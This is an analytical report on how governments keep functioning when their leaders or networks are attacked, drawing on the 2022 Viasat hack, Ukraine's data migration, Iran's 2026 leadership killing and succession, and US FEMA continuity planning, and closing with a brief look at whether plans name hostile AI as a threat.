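Some of the continuity arrangements appear to have been ready beforehand. Ukraine's constitution makes the speaker of parliament acting president if the president dies. The authorities moved the cabinet to western Ukraine. In March, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken said the Ukrainians had continuity plans but declined to describe them. Zelensky survived, so these plans also went untested.

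False reports soon spread that Zelensky had fled or told the army to surrender. On the evening of 25 February he filmed himself in the street with the prime minister and three other senior figures, and said they were all still in Kyiv. The next morning he made another video outside his office to deny the rumours, according to The Moscow Times' *Defiant Zelensky Says Staying in Kyiv as Russia Attacks* (2022). In mid-March hackers put a fake video of Zelensky surrendering on a Ukrainian news site. The fake was crude, the government had warned people to expect such videos, and he quickly posted a denial. By then Ukrainians had seen so many real videos of him that a sudden surrender was hard to believe.

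### The Viasat attack

The invasion began with a cyberattack on KA-SAT, a satellite internet service that the Ukrainian military used. Modems in Ukraine began sending malicious traffic at about 03:02 UTC on 24 February, according to Halans' *Viasat Ukraine Case Study*. That was 5:02 a.m. in Kyiv, within minutes of the first missiles. The hackers had entered the part of the network that manages customers' modems, and they used ordinary management commands to overwrite data the modems needed to connect. The attack did not damage the satellite.

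Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) reports that the attack affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe, all on one consumer section of the network. In Germany, operators lost their remote connection to 5,800 wind turbines, though the turbines kept running. The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents* reports that investigators later identified a second attack, which flooded the network with requests and made it harder for working modems to reconnect. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia.

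The effect on Ukrainian command is less clear. In March 2022 Victor Zhora, a Ukrainian cybersecurity official, spoke of a "huge loss in communications", according to a Reuters report cited in Steinbrecher's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*. But in September Zhora told the journalist Kim Zetter that people had misunderstood him. He said the military mainly used landlines and kept the satellite link as a backup, so the loss would have been huge only if the landlines had failed too. Ukraine had good reason to play down the damage during a war, but his later account fits the fact that the army kept fighting as a coordinated force.

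Viasat sent distributors about 30,000 replacement modems over the following weeks, but Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, provided a replacement sooner. On 26 February Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked Musk on Twitter for access to Starlink. Musk switched it on that day, and the first terminals arrived two days later. SpaceX had already been seeking permission to operate in Ukraine for about six weeks, and it treated the minister's tweet as approval.

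Starlink uses thousands of satellites and small terminals that are easy to move, so it was harder to disable than KA-SAT. But it made Ukraine's forces depend on one foreign company. When a software fault shut Starlink down worldwide for about two and a half hours in July 2025, Ukrainian units lost their connections along the whole front.

### Moving the state's records abroad

A government also needs its registers of people, property and taxes, because without them it can't easily pay pensions or prove who owns a house. Before 2022, Ukrainian rules largely required these records to stay on servers inside the country, where missiles could reach them.

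Ukraine's parliament passed a law on cloud services on 17 February 2022, one week before the invasion. On the day the invasion began, staff from Amazon's cloud business met the Ukrainian ambassador in London and listed the records that most needed saving. According to Amazon, it then flew suitcase-sized storage devices to Poland, and couriers took them into Ukraine to be filled. In early March the government still saw moving records abroad as a fallback, and Zhora said it would rather protect them at home. On 12 March a cabinet decree allowed ministries to keep copies in foreign data centres during martial law.

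By June Amazon had helped move 10 million gigabytes of data from ministries, universities and companies. Microsoft, which hosted other government data, reported that an early Russian missile strike had hit a government data centre. Both companies sell cloud storage, so they had a reason to advertise their success, but Ukraine's public services did keep running.

The transfer protected the seventh and eighth essential functions, the economy and public services. It did little for command in the first days, because most of the data left the country later. Ukraine was fortunate that its data centres survived long enough to be copied. (Other countries have since made similar arrangements in peacetime.)

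### What made the difference?

| | United States, 2001 | Ukraine, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | Good for moving leaders, poor for stopping hijacked airliners | Good for dispersing the army, thin for defending the president's office |
| Commercial networks | Most agencies learned of the first crash from CNN | Mobile phones and the internet carried Zelensky's videos |
| Outside help | Little needed | Intelligence and weapons before the invasion, Starlink within days, data storage over months |
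| Visible leaders | Bush was mostly out of sight until evening | Zelensky appeared in Kyiv from the start |

Military preparation probably did most to save Ukraine's government in the first two days. If Russia had held Hostomel airport and flown in thousands of troops, it might have killed or captured Zelensky soon after he made a brave video. Foreign intelligence helped, since the head of the CIA had warned Zelensky in January that Russia would try to seize the airport. Most other foreign help arrived after the most dangerous hours.

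Zelensky's decision to stay mattered more as the war went on. Both Moscow and Washington had expected him to flee, according to Online.UA's *Zelensky shocked Russia and the US*, and staying raised morale. By August, about 90 per cent of Ukrainians approved of him, according to Michigan Public's *Volodymyr Zelenskyy went from comedian to icon of democracy* (2023). Invasions usually raise a leader's popularity, so his visibility can't fully explain that figure. Staying was also a gamble, because a single successful strike on him would have caused a succession crisis. American planners had protected Bush from that risk on September 11 by keeping him away from Washington, but for hours few people knew where he was.

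The U.S. continuity plan had little effect on the outcome of the September 11 attack. The attack was over by 10:03 a.m., four minutes after the White House asked for the plan to be activated, and the passengers of United 93 did more than any government system to protect Washington.

Both governments could also rely on public networks that their attackers had mostly left alone. Al-Qaeda did not try to disable telephones, though a collapsing building wrecked a Manhattan exchange that served about 200,000 lines. Russia could have done much more damage, but it may have expected to take over Ukraine's networks intact, and its own soldiers often used Ukrainian mobile phones. Ukraine's internet was also hard to shut down because it had many small providers and no dominant one, much like the distributed networks Baran had recommended.

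Neither case shows how a government would cope if its leaders were attacked and public networks failed at the same time. Ukraine had a partial test of network failure on 12 December 2023, when hackers wiped thousands of servers at Kyivstar, its largest mobile operator. About 24 million customers lost service, some for several days, and air-raid sirens failed in some towns. People bought SIM cards from other companies, and the army, which had separate links, was largely unaffected. By then the front lines were hundreds of kilometres from Kyiv, and Zelensky's survival was not in doubt.

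## What did the killing of Iran's leaders in 2026 show?

Iran came much closer to that test on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked its leaders, air defences and communications on the same morning. An Israeli strike killed Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader since 1989, who made the final decision on every major issue. Several of his top commanders died too. But Iran began striking back within hours, and nine months later the Islamic Republic was still in power under a leader the public had not seen since the war began.

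### The strike and its victims

Missiles hit Khamenei's compound in central Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., according to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times as *How CIA intelligence enabled the strike that killed Iran’s supreme leader* (2026). Security chiefs were in one building and Khamenei was in another nearby. The attackers had planned to strike at night but changed the time when the CIA learned of the gathering.

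Early lists of the dead are unreliable. Iran's state news agency confirmed the deaths of Mohammad Pakpour, who commanded the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and Ali Shamkhani, the secretary of the Defence Council. The defence minister, Aziz Nasirzadeh, also died, and the president appointed a caretaker two days later. *After Khamenei* (Vatanka, 2026) adds Abdolrahim Mousavi, the chief of the armed forces general staff. He is easy to confuse with Majid Mousavi, the Guards' aerospace commander, whom Israel had expected at the meeting. Some lists also include commanders such as Hossein Salami, whom Israel had already killed in the 12-day war of June 2025.

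For the rest of that day, Iranians heard Israeli officials say that Khamenei was dead, while Iran's foreign ministry said he was "safe and sound" and two Iranian news agencies reported that he was still in command. State media confirmed his death early on 1 March. Until then, an Iranian officer who believed his own government would have kept waiting for Khamenei's orders.

### Choosing a successor under fire

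Under Article 111 of Iran's constitution, Khamenei's powers passed to a council of three: President Masoud Pezeshkian, judiciary head Gholam-Hossein Mohseni-Ejei and senior cleric Alireza Arafi. On paper, they commanded the armed forces and could decide on war and peace. Vatanka notes that they had not chosen one another and that nobody had groomed them for the job.

Only the Assembly of Experts, a body of 88 senior clerics, could choose a permanent leader. Israel threatened to kill whoever it chose and anyone who took part in choosing. Accounts of what followed rely heavily on unnamed insiders, and they conflict, but the sequence was roughly this:

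1. On 3 March, after several failed attempts to meet in person, the Assembly voted online. Khamenei's second son, Mojtaba, reportedly won. Bombs hit the Assembly's office in the city of Qom that day, before the count was complete, according to the broadcaster Iran International.
2. Ali Larijani, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, objected that the constitution required members to vote in person. He called off the announcement, citing the risk to Mojtaba's life, according to the New York Times.
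3. On 5 March members heard a will in which the elder Khamenei asked for a vote in person and for his family not to succeed him, according to the New York Times.
4. On 8 March the Assembly voted again. The New York Times reported that couriers carried the ballots by hand, but Iran International said that at least 59 members met in person.
5. Early on 9 March the Assembly announced that it had chosen Mojtaba Khamenei unanimously. The New York Times put his support at 59 of the 88 members, the smallest number that makes two-thirds.

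*How Iran's regime maintains its grip on power despite devastating losses*, by George and Ledur, reports that Iranian state media announced after the attack in Qom that Assembly members would vote remotely. Remote voting kept the succession going but gave Mojtaba's opponents a legal objection. The Assembly had to decide during the war whether such a vote was valid, and everyone knew whom the answer would help. Guards commanders were meanwhile pressing members to vote for Mojtaba, and eight members said they would boycott the second session because of the pressure, according to Iran International.

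The American line of succession has many gaps, but the next person can take over without anyone having to meet. In Iran, electors had to gather to choose a new leader, which gave the attackers a second target. They could delay the choice by making it dangerous to meet. The interim council limited the damage by ensuring that somebody lawfully held the office for the nine days between the strike and the announcement of the new leader.

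### How the attackers found the leadership

Israel had hacked nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras years earlier, according to *Years of surveillance, minutes of execution* (2026), a Financial Times report in The Irish Times. Khamenei was difficult to watch directly, but his bodyguards and drivers could be tracked through their homes, cars and working hours. By following them, Israeli analysts learned whom each man protected and what a normal day at the compound looked like. Software did much of the sorting that analysts had once done by hand.

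The cameras and intercepted phone data indicated that the meeting was going ahead. The Americans also had a human source, two people told the Financial Times. Israeli doctrine requires two senior officers, working separately, to confirm that a target is present. This guards against error in the same way as the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, but here it helped the attackers avoid striking when their target was absent.

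Shortly before the strike, Israel interfered with mobile phone service near the compound so that the guards' phones seemed busy to anyone calling to warn them. A dead line might have alarmed callers more than a busy signal.

Khamenei had two bunkers that Israel's bombs could not have penetrated, a person familiar with the operation told the Financial Times. Antonio Giustozzi, a researcher at RUSI, writes in *Managing chaos* that Khamenei had moved almost entirely underground after the 2025 war and changed bunkers often. But according to Giustozzi, Khamenei still wanted proper meetings with senior colleagues and did not want them to suffer the indignity of being led through tunnels. So the meeting took place above ground, with much of the high command in one place. President Carter's planners had met the same problem in 1980, when they found that their safest hiding places were poor places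 to govern from.

A former official told the New York Times that during the earlier war, in June 2025, the United States watched how Khamenei and the Guards moved and communicated under pressure, and later used what it learned to predict his movements. A continuity plan may therefore protect leaders less well the second time they use it.

Nearly all of this comes from unnamed officials on the attacking side, who have reasons to advertise their skill and hide their best methods. The CIA's role is well supported, since The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also cited a person familiar with the operation who described months of tracking and the change of timing. But Representative Mike Turner told CBS News that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had assured him the United States did not target Khamenei, which may be true in the narrow sense that Israel fired the missiles.

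### Mosaic defence

Iran had spent about 20 years preparing for the loss of its commanders. After the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, its military planners developed "mosaic defence", which breaks the forces into many pieces that can each fight alone. Mohammad Ali Jafari, who led the Guards from 2007 to 2019, divided the command into 31 parts that could function if others were destroyed, according to The National's *Iran’s 'mosaic defence'*. The arrangement has two main elements:

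- **Named replacements.** Each commander has a line of successors, so a unit doesn't need to ask the capital who is in charge.
- **Set plans.** Each unit has instructions that it can follow without further orders.

Iran reorganised its forces again after the 2025 war because it expected more attacks on its leaders. Ahmad Vahidi took over as Guards commander in March 2026, after Israel had killed his two immediate predecessors in less than nine months.

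Giustozzi writes that once the war began, the Guards left their offices and barracks, formed small teams and kept changing where they met. Their headquarters gave up direct control of the branches, such as the navy and the aerospace force, and each branch also decentralised. Little is publicly known about how the teams communicated, but with fewer fixed offices and routine meetings, there would have been less for the cameras to record.

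Mosaic defence is a broad form of predelegation, so it brings the same always/never dilemma that nuclear planners faced. Suppose each of 31 commands has a 2 per cent chance in any week of hitting something that national leaders would have told it to leave alone. If they err independently, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47

A single headquarters with the same error rate would make such a mistake in about one week out of 50. The figures are invented. In practice, one badly worded instruction could also lead many commands to make the same mistake at once.

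### What survived and what broke down

Iran attacked Israel, Qatar and Bahrain within hours. Six days into the war, European and Arab officials told George and Ledur that they saw no significant defections and no uprising. The police and the Basij, a volunteer militia, were still patrolling. These forces carry light weapons, so they could leave their buildings before a strike and come back later. Gregory Brew, an analyst at the Eurasia Group, thought that most of the government buildings under attack were probably empty.

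Some members of the security forces did not report for duty. One European official thought they might have had orders to stay away from barracks. Dispersal and desertion can look much the same from outside, so early reports of either call for caution.

Iran's air defences failed to warn the leadership, its navy lost most of its ships, and the attackers destroyed a large part of its missile stockpile and the means of making more. The rate of Iranian attacks fell within days, then rose again on the sixth day. Internet access almost disappeared. On 17 March Israel killed Larijani, one of the few politicians whom both the Guards and foreign negotiators took seriously.

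Associated Press' *Who holds the reins of power in Iran* reports that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Iran's command was in "utter chaos". He had an obvious interest in saying so, and forces in complete chaos could not have kept up a regional campaign for weeks. But forces that follow existing plans can keep fighting for some time without anyone directing them.

### Attacks that leaders may not have ordered

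On 1 March Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told Al Jazeera that military units were "independent and somehow isolated" and were acting on general instructions they had received in advance. The interviewer asked about attacks on Gulf countries, including Oman, which had been mediating between Iran and the United States. "What happened in Oman was not our choice," Araghchi replied. He said the government had already told the forces to be careful about their targets.

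If that was true, a local commander had attacked the mediator the government needed to end the war. But Araghchi had a diplomatic reason to deny responsibility. An insider told the Financial Times that Khamenei and his commanders had prepared the regional campaign before the war, according to Politis' *FT*. Giustozzi's sources in the Guards said that the plan for retaliation had changed twice since the war began, which suggests that someone was still making decisions centrally.

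These accounts are compatible. Khamenei could have approved attacks across the Gulf in general, and a commander could then have picked a target in Oman that the surviving politicians would have spared. No public evidence establishes who chose the target.

Pezeshkian's experience is clearer evidence that civilians had lost control. In the first days of March, while he was one of the three men who formally commanded the armed forces, he apologised to Gulf states for Iranian attacks. This angered the Guards, and he had to take back part of what he said, according to Nation.Africa's *With top figures dead, who is now running Iran?*, a Reuters guide. Giustozzi reports that the Guards had asked him to concentrate on civilian government. The chain of command failed at its last step, because the people who were supposed to carry out his policy didn't want to. Succession and authentication weren't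 the problem, since everyone knew who Pezeshkian was and what office he held.

Stopping a war tests command more than continuing one, because every unit has to receive the order and obey it. Iran accepted a ceasefire in April and later signed a memorandum with the United States, so its leaders had evidently regained a good deal of control. Iran has carried out intermittent attacks in the Gulf since then. Officials and experts mostly read these as deliberate pressure, though outsiders would struggle to tell a deliberate attack from an unauthorised one.

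### A leader nobody has seen

Mojtaba Khamenei had strong reasons to hide. The strike that killed his father also wounded him, according to American and Israeli officials, and Israel had promised to kill any successor. His first message, on 12 March, was in writing only. In July he stayed away from his father's state funeral. He did not even send a written message to the main ceremonies, according to *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026).

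The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran’s new leadership is younger, savvier, ruthless, and even more hard-line* reports that Iran's new leader was probably moving among bunkers and other secure places, and that intermediaries relayed most of his decisions. That makes him harder to find than his father, who died because he insisted on meeting people. But it also slows decisions, and a general who receives an order has to trust whoever brings it. The intermediaries also control much of what the leader hears. There is no public evidence that any of them has forged or altered an order, but few people would be able to notice if one had.

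With so little evidence, informed observers disagree about who governs. In July, Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) described a group making decisions and said Mojtaba's power was unclear. Raz Zimmt, an Israeli specialist on Iran, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that month that Mojtaba was clearly making the strategic decisions. By December, Azizi (2026) judged in *Tehran Games* that Mojtaba was consolidating his power.

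His appointments partly support that view. In August he made Mohsen Rezaei, a hardline former head of the Guards, his representative on the Supreme National Security Council. According to Pourostad's *Iran's Security Reshuffle Exposes Rift Dating Back To Cease-Fire Deal*, political factions in Tehran took the appointment as proof that he had never fully supported the memorandum with Washington. Rezaei now runs the council. AGSI's *Mohsen Rezaei at the Helm of Iran’s Supreme National Security Council* warns that the council could paralyse strategic decisions under him, though it could also prove constructive.

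On 2 December an influential clerical society in Qom declared Mojtaba a *marja*, a senior authority whose religious rulings believers may follow. He received this recognition after less than nine months in office, while his father had waited five years. Other senior clerics do not have to accept the declaration, but it may strengthen his claim to office, which rests on a disputed wartime vote. Stephen N R notes in *Unseen for nine months* that Iran had still released no new photograph or recording of Mojtaba. By then the country was under an American naval blockade, and security officials were taking over work from Pezeshkian's government in areas such as energy and food supply.

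### What studies of leader killing have found

Researchers have tried to measure what usually happens after an attack on a leader. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied national leaders in *Hit or Miss?* (2009). Three political scientists studied armed groups: Jenna Jordan in *When Heads Roll* (2009), Patrick Johnston in *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012) and Bryan Price in *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012).

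| Study | Sample | Comparison | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Olken | 298 attempts to assassinate national leaders, 1875–2004, of which 59 succeeded | Leaders who died and leaders who survived | After an autocrat's death, a move towards democracy was about 13 percentage points more likely. Small conflicts tended to intensify |
| Jordan | 298 cases of terrorist groups losing leaders, 1945–2004 | Groups that lost leaders and groups that did not | Losing a leader did not generally make collapse more likely. Older, larger and religious groups were the most resilient |
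| Johnston | 118 attempts to kill or capture insurgent leaders, in 90 campaigns, 1975–2003 | Successful and failed attempts | After a success, governments were more likely to win and violence was more likely to fall |
| Price | 207 terrorist groups, 1970–2008 | Groups that lost leaders and groups that did not, over their lifetimes | Groups that lost leaders ended sooner, but the effect shrank with age and had largely gone after about 20 years |

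(The two totals of 298 are a coincidence.)

Jones and Olken, and separately Johnston, use a stronger method than Jordan and Price. Whether a bullet kills a leader or just misses is partly luck, so failed attempts show roughly what would have happened if the leader had lived. Jordan and Price compare groups that may have differed from the start. A government might target the leaders of the most dangerous groups, which would make killing leaders look useless, or it might catch the leaders of groups that were already collapsing, which would make killing them look effective.

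Jordan and Price also disagree partly because Jordan looked for groups that collapsed soon after losing a leader, while Price followed groups for longer and argued that the damage often takes years to show.

Both, though, would have predicted that an organisation as old and large as the Islamic Republic would survive. It was 47 years old, with a large bureaucracy and many experienced deputies. The comparison is loose, because a terrorist group lacks state institutions such as a tax office, and a whole state cannot go into hiding.

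Only Jones and Olken studied heads of state, and most of the assassins in their study were individuals or small groups with guns and bombs. In Iran two foreign air forces were also bombing the country, so it is impossible to separate the effect of one death from that of the war. Iran has not moved towards democracy, but this is only weak evidence against Jones and Olken's finding, partly because nine months is a short time. Even if the finding applies fully to Iran, a rise of 13 percentage points means that about 87 of every 100 assassinations of autocrats would make no difference to whether the country moved towards democracy.

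None of the four studies measured whether a government could still issue orders and have people obey them in the first hours or days, which is what continuity planners most need to know. All four would count a regime as having survived even if it had been paralysed for a week.

### Two readings of the Iranian case

Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group thinks the attackers were misled by their own rhetoric. He told the Associated Press that they treated Iran like a terrorist organisation that would collapse without its leaders, when it was a state with "multiple layers of leadership". The evidence for this is good. Replacements took over, the interim council formed as the constitution required, and the security forces held together. By mid-March American intelligence agencies also expected the regime to remain in place, according to *Decapitation strikes unlikely to topple Iran's regime*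 (Vatanka, 2026).

According to the same assessment, the regime was weakened and more hardline, and the Guards had greater control. Burcu Ozcelik of RUSI argues that the fixation on "regime collapse" hides how much the system has already changed. Elected civilians lost influence, and the new supreme leader took office with the Guards' support, although his father had reportedly opposed hereditary succession. Vaez himself says that "the Revolutionary Guard is the state now".

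The strike did not cause all of this. The Guards had been gaining influence for decades, and Mojtaba was a leading contender before the war. Nor was the government moderate before then, having put down mass protests in January with great violence. But the war did give the Guards an advantage. Clerics and politicians had to meet to exercise their power, at a time when meetings were deadly and offices were targets. The Guards were the one institution that could still operate, because they had trained to work without gathering.

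The more optimistic reading is right that the state survived, and the other is right about who ended up controlling it. For an attacker who wants a friendlier or more cautious government, the killings look like a failure. That should be little reassurance to a democracy planning for the same kind of attack, because it could copy mosaic defence, keep fighting and still find afterwards that its elected leaders could not give orders to its armed forces.

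## How prepared are governments today?

Iranian commanders kept fighting in 2026 partly because they had stopped relying on fixed offices. Civilian agencies in the United States are supposed to be reducing their reliance on fixed offices too. Their older continuity plans assumed that selected staff would have enough warning to travel to an alternate site. In its 2023 directive, FEMA told them to plan for disruptions that come with "little to no warning", and to make more everyday use of the people, offices and networks they already have elsewhere.

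### From relocating to spreading out

An agency starts by listing its essential functions. It then works out what each function needs under four headings, which FEMA calls planning factors: staff and organisation, equipment and systems, information and data, and sites. A food-safety office, for example, might need an official with the legal power to act, a working laboratory, records of past outbreaks and a building with electricity. The agency assesses how each of these could fail and chooses among four remedies, which FEMA set out in August 2024:

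- **Distribution** spreads people, equipment, data and sites across the country all the time.
- **Relocation** moves headquarters staff to an alternate site once something has happened.
- **Devolution** transfers legal authority to different staff who already work far from headquarters.
- **Hardening** protects what the agency has where it is.

Distribution suits a surprise attack best because nobody has to activate it. Devolution can also be almost immediate, since no one travels, while staff who relocate have up to 12 hours to start work. But FEMA accepts that an agency can't distribute every operation. Spreading people out also helps little against a failure that affects every office at once, such as the loss of a shared login system.

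Other federal policies have had mixed effects on continuity of government. In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal employees back to their offices full-time, although telework had dispersed agencies' staff at little cost and FEMA requires agencies to test telework every year. In July the agriculture department announced that it would cut its Washington-area staff from about 4,600 to no more than 2,000 and move many of the others to five regional hubs, which would put more of the department out of reach of an attack on the capital.

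### When headquarters goes silent

The person responsible for activating a continuity plan may be killed in an attack, so FEMA tells agencies to prepare two kinds of trigger. An active trigger is a decision by the White House or the agency's own leaders. A passive trigger applies when no leader is available, and staff activate the plan themselves once they see that conditions set in advance have been met.

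This is a civilian form of predelegation, with lower stakes because a regional office that takes over by mistake can usually hand authority back. Still, if a cyberattack cuts off headquarters without harming anyone there, the regional office may take charge while headquarters is still issuing orders. FEMA requires plans to specify how and when control passes to the second site and back. But if staff at the two sites can't reach each other, they face the same problem as the two groups of ministers trying to transfer power over an unreliable radio link.

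Each leadership post in an agency must have at least three successors, listed by position. Where possible, the head of a cabinet department or other major agency must have at least one successor who works far away from them. The presidential line of succession has no such distance requirement.

FEMA ranks communication channels using a scheme called PACE: primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. An office might start with the internet or a landline, then try a mobile phone, a satellite phone and finally a radio. FEMA warns that the recipient rarely monitors the third channel unless the two sides have arranged it beforehand.

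A PACE plan, which lists backup channels in the order to try them, helps only when people can tell that a channel has failed. To use one against intruders such as Salt Typhoon, an agency would need a rule for abandoning a channel that still seems to work. In June 2026, Trump told the head of the National Security Agency to recommend a policy on secure voice and video links between civilian agencies, the military and the intelligence services (White House, *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems*, 2026).

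### COGCON

When the government has some warning, it can prepare using the Continuity of Government Readiness Conditions (COGCON), a four-level scale similar to the military's DEFCON. The scale focuses on emergencies in the Washington area, credible threats to the area, and anything that affects the National Essential Functions, according to the Department of Energy's *Continuity of Government Readiness Conditions (COGCON)*. The White House's *National Continuity Policy Implementation Plan* (2007) includes a detailed public version.

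| Level | Time to put the plan fully into operation | Staff at alternate sites | Leaders and successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (normal) | 12 hours | None | No special tracking |
| 3 | 8 hours | None, unless needed to meet the 8-hour limit | Agencies track their locations daily |
| 2 | 4 hours | Enough to activate the site within 4 hours | At least one successor stays outside the Washington area |
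| 1 | Immediate, with a status report within 2 hours | Enough to perform essential functions without notice | At least one successor works at an alternate site |

The plan allows four hours to go from level 3 to level 2, and another four to reach level 1, so the scale helps only if someone raises the level well before an attack. It is better suited to a crisis that builds over several days, or to an event such as the State of the Union address, when the government reportedly goes to level 3.

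Raising the level has drawbacks. At level 1, an agency is in effect running two headquarters, which it can't do indefinitely. Each change also gives an enemy a chance to watch who moves and where they go, as the United States reportedly did with Iran's leaders in June 2025.

The 2007 version may no longer be current. FEMA has replaced a directive that included a COGCON matrix, and FEMA's August 2024 text mentions "Readiness Levels" without listing them.

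### Which policy is in force?

FEMA's directives carry out a National Continuity Policy that President Obama issued in July 2016. In December 2020 President Trump added an order on "mission resilience", which encouraged the move away from relying on warning. On 19 January 2025, the day before he left office, President Biden issued a new National Continuity Policy memorandum. He also issued an order that day (White House, 2025) that revoked most of Trump's order and replaced a reference to its executive committee with one to a "Restricted Principals Committee" described in the memorandum.

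The Biden administration does not appear to have published the memorandum. The Federation of American Scientists' list of Biden's national security memoranda omits it, but the list has other gaps, so this is only weak evidence. According to the same page, earlier presidents' directives stay in effect until someone rescinds or supersedes them. Without the memorandum's text, outsiders can't tell whether it superseded Obama's policy or left part of it in place.

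In March 2025, Trump's order *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* gave his national security adviser 180 days to review all national continuity policies and recommend which to revise, rescind or replace. The deadline passed in September 2025. The *National Resilience Strategy*, which the White House published in June 2026, mentions neither the review nor the policies of 2016 and 2025.

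The strategy supports what FEMA was already doing by calling for command and operations to be distributed across the country's regions, so that the president can always carry out the duties of the office. FEMA still tells agencies to prepare for all hazards, but the White House thinks this approach "has reached the limit of its utility" and wants spending to follow a National Risk Register. It also wants planners to work from realistic assessments, not "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios".

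The strategy does not cancel FEMA's directives. A continuity manager who has read only the public texts would therefore conclude that the detailed rules from 2023 and 2024 still apply, but would also know that the White House dislikes the principle behind them.

### Evidence of readiness

FEMA collects a good deal of evidence about whether agencies are ready. Agencies report to FEMA every month, assess their own plans every quarter, and must show in a yearly exercise that they can keep command of their organisation. FEMA's evaluators also check each agency every two years. Outsiders know what FEMA measures, but they can't see how well each agency scores because FEMA doesn't publish the results agency by agency.

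Some of the tests are also easier than an attack would be. FEMA regularly checks whether officials answer emergency notifications, which go out by email, telephone and text message. A high response rate shows that officials pay attention when those networks are working, but it is little evidence of what would happen if an attacker had disabled them.

In a 2004 audit, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that agencies' continuity plans included functions that seemed secondary while leaving out many programmes that greatly affected the public. FEMA now requires agencies to analyse each function in turn, which addresses that fault in principle, but the audit is too old to show whether they do it well.

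FEMA's active workforce fell from about 25,800 at the start of 2025 to about 23,350 that June, according to the GAO. These figures cover the whole agency, most of which works on disasters, so they don't show how many continuity specialists left. CISA, which helps agencies with cyberattacks and emergency communications, lost roughly a third of its staff during 2025. In January 2025, the administration dismissed the members of the review board that had investigated the theft of Microsoft's signing key and was then investigating Salt Typhoon.

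Agencies must be able to continue their essential functions for at least 30 days. The Pentagon now wants its bases to last three times as long. Many agencies would need fuel deliveries to last even 30 days. FEMA acknowledges that federal and local governments depend on private suppliers to fuel their generators and vehicles, and that in an emergency very few vendors might have to serve everyone while their own supply is interrupted. Testing agencies on generator power one at a time would not reveal this problem.

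### The national cyber incident plan

A separate plan, the National Cyber Incident Response Plan of December 2016, covers large cyberattacks. It puts the FBI in charge of pursuing the attacker and the Department of Homeland Security in charge of helping victims protect their systems. The intelligence agencies support both. Officials rate each incident from 0 to 5. An incident at level 3 or above counts as significant, and the agencies form a joint group to coordinate their work. Level 5, an emergency, means an imminent threat to large-scale infrastructure services, the stability of the national government or American lives.

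This is the closest link between cyber planning and continuity of government, because an attack that threatens the government's stability may also require agencies to activate their continuity plans. The scale depends mainly on consequences, so officials can use it before they know who is responsible. It works less well for an intruder who is only listening, because the incident might look moderate for months and then reach level 5 within minutes, when the intruder cuts the lines or sends a false order.

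CISA released a draft of an updated plan in December 2024 and asked for comments. It had not issued a final version by the end of 2025.

### How other countries prepare

Sweden has dealt with some legal problems that Congress has left open. If the country is at war or in danger of it, a War Delegation of 50 members of parliament and the speaker can replace the full 349-member parliament. Members are chosen in advance, so laws can pass without special elections or disputes over a quorum. The constitution also bars parliament and the government from making decisions in occupied territory, which gives officials elsewhere a reason to disregard ministers captured there.

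Swedish households receive a booklet on crisis and war that tells them to treat any claim that resistance has ended as false. This form of authentication needs no equipment and works against a perfect imitation of the prime minister. But people might also disbelieve the announcement of a genuine ceasefire, so the government would need another way to prove it was real.

Estonia moved copies of its most important records abroad well before Ukraine did. Under a 2017 agreement, it keeps them on its own servers in a data centre in Luxembourg. Luxembourg treats the space much like an embassy and can't enter it without permission. The records include the registers of people, land and businesses. If Estonia lost its own data centres, its officials could still establish who its citizens were and what they owned.

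A copy of government data abroad doesn't protect the means of signing orders. In 2017 researchers found a flaw in the chips of about 750,000 Estonian identity cards, which people use to sign documents and reach government services online. Nobody is known to have exploited it, but the government had to suspend the affected cards' digital certificates until their holders updated them. Estonia's digital state was well prepared for the loss of a building, but its identity cards still had a common-cause failure.

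Taiwan's greatest worry is its communications with the outside world. In February 2023, ships apparently cut both undersea cables to its Matsu islands, and residents had very poor internet access for about 50 days. The government has since set up satellite terminals at hundreds of sites to keep officials connected. The terminals can carry only a small fraction of the cables' traffic, so a wartime government would have to decide whose messages to send first. Taiwan's ten-day military exercise in July 2025 began with simulated attacks on command systems and infrastructure. This is better practice for a technological attack than an exercise that starts with an invasion fleet.

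Britain is unusually open about weaknesses in its government's cybersecurity. In January 2025 its National Audit Office reported that independent assessors had found significant gaps in the cyber defences of 58 critical government systems. Departments were also using at least 228 outdated systems, and one in three cybersecurity posts was vacant or filled by temporary staff. Publishing such a report gives enemies some information, but it also lets Parliament ask ministers what they have fixed. The lack of a similar American report does not mean that American systems are in better condition.

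### Do any plans name AI as an attacker?

The main public American continuity texts do not appear to name an AI system acting on its own as a possible attacker, though secret plans may. FEMA lists hostile states, cyber incidents, severe weather and power cuts among the events that might activate an agency's plan. The 2024 update of FEMA's *Continuity Guidance Circular* (2018), which is for a wider audience, begins with threats from other states, the climate and cyberspace. The White House's 2026 strategy mentions AI only as a technology to build and adopt.

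For many purposes the omission does not matter, because the all-hazards approach covers threats that no one has listed. That protection would weaken if the White House replaced the approach with a risk register, because a threat missing from the register might get no money. Officials might well leave hostile AI off the register as "speculative". They could instead list it as a low-probability risk with very severe consequences, which would not require them to agree on when it might happen.

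In 2022, the US Congress passed a law requiring the government to assess global catastrophic risks. The assessment, which RAND produced in 2024, covered AI as well as nuclear war and pandemics. Britain's 2023 National Risk Register also included AI, but as a long-term "chronic" risk, separate from the emergencies for which it described specific scenarios.

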